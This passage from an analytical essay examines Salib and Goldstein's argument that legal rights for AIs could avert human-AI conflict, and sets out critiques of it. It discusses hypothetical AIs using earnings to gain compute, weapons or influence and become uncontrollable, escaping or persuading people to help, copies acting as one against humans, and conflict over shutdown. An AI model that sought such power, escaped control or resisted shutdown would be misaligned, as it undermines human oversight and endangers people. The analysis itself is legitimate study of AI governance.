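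A war might also be hard to limit once it began. Goldstein notes that countries often spare each other's cities and civilians to protect their own, but AIs may have neither. He suggests giving them a territory, possibly Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. A separate territory would do little while AIs ran in data centres inside human cities.

### Would rights speed up the loss of control?

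Rights would let AIs grow rich, and they could spend the money on computing power, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights would make little difference to AIs that people can easily control, or to AIs that could defeat people at will. For AIs between these extremes, they expect conflict anyway if AIs have no rights, so rights would at worst delay it. They concede that the delay could be disastrous if an AI that people might have defeated used its earnings to become unbeatable. To reduce this danger, they would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

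Salib and Goldstein's reply depends on conflict being almost certain without rights, which follows from the payoffs they chose. If people could control AIs for many years, or learn to build AIs that shared their goals, they would give up some of that control for little benefit by granting rights early. Salib and Goldstein also argue that an AI that needed only money to become dangerous was probably never easy to control, because it could have escaped or persuaded people to help it. But persuasion and escape can fail, and a legal bank account would be a much more reliable source of money.

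They expect people to unite and withdraw the rights if AIs do something frightening. That would limit the danger, but an AI that knows people can cancel its rights in an emergency has less reason to count on future trade.

Assadi argues that paying AIs wages would also give companies a stronger commercial reason to solve the alignment problem, because they could recover their training costs only from AIs that chose to repay them. But companies might instead train AIs simply to hand over their wages, which would not make those AIs care about anyone else.

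### Who could prevent a conflict

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humanity acts as one player, so condition 6 never arises. In practice, an AI's developer decides whether to shut it down and keeps most of the benefit, while everyone the AI might attack shares the risk. Suppose replacing a troublesome AI is worth 10 to its developer but carries a 1% chance of a conflict that would do 10,000 worth of harm to the world. The expected harm is 100, but a developer that bears only a hundredth of it counts it as 1 and goes ahead. The same bias could lead the developer to keep running a profitable AI that it ought to shut down. Its engineers would suffer in a conflict like everyone else and might see the danger first, but managers can overrule or replace them.

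Businesses and households that relied on AI would have a strong interest in peace. They might keep their government from attacking AIs rashly, but they might also stop it from shutting down a dangerous system in time. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI would have less to lose from a conflict. Goldstein warns that leaders could start a conflict with AIs to distract voters from problems at home, as some scholars think Argentina's rulers did when they seized the Falklands.

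AIs with property and customers would also lose from a war, but they would need some way to restrain the others. Salib and Goldstein think that many copies of one AI with the same goals might act as a single decision-maker, with no peaceful faction to object. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs, so that they would find it harder to unite against people. But divided AIs would also find it harder to make peace, because none of them could make promises on behalf of the rest.

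Goldstein also proposes bringing AIs into democratic institutions, hoping to extend the democratic peace to them. But an AI with backup copies might have less to fear from a war than the citizens in Kant's argument did, and if each copy could vote, AIs could soon outvote humans.
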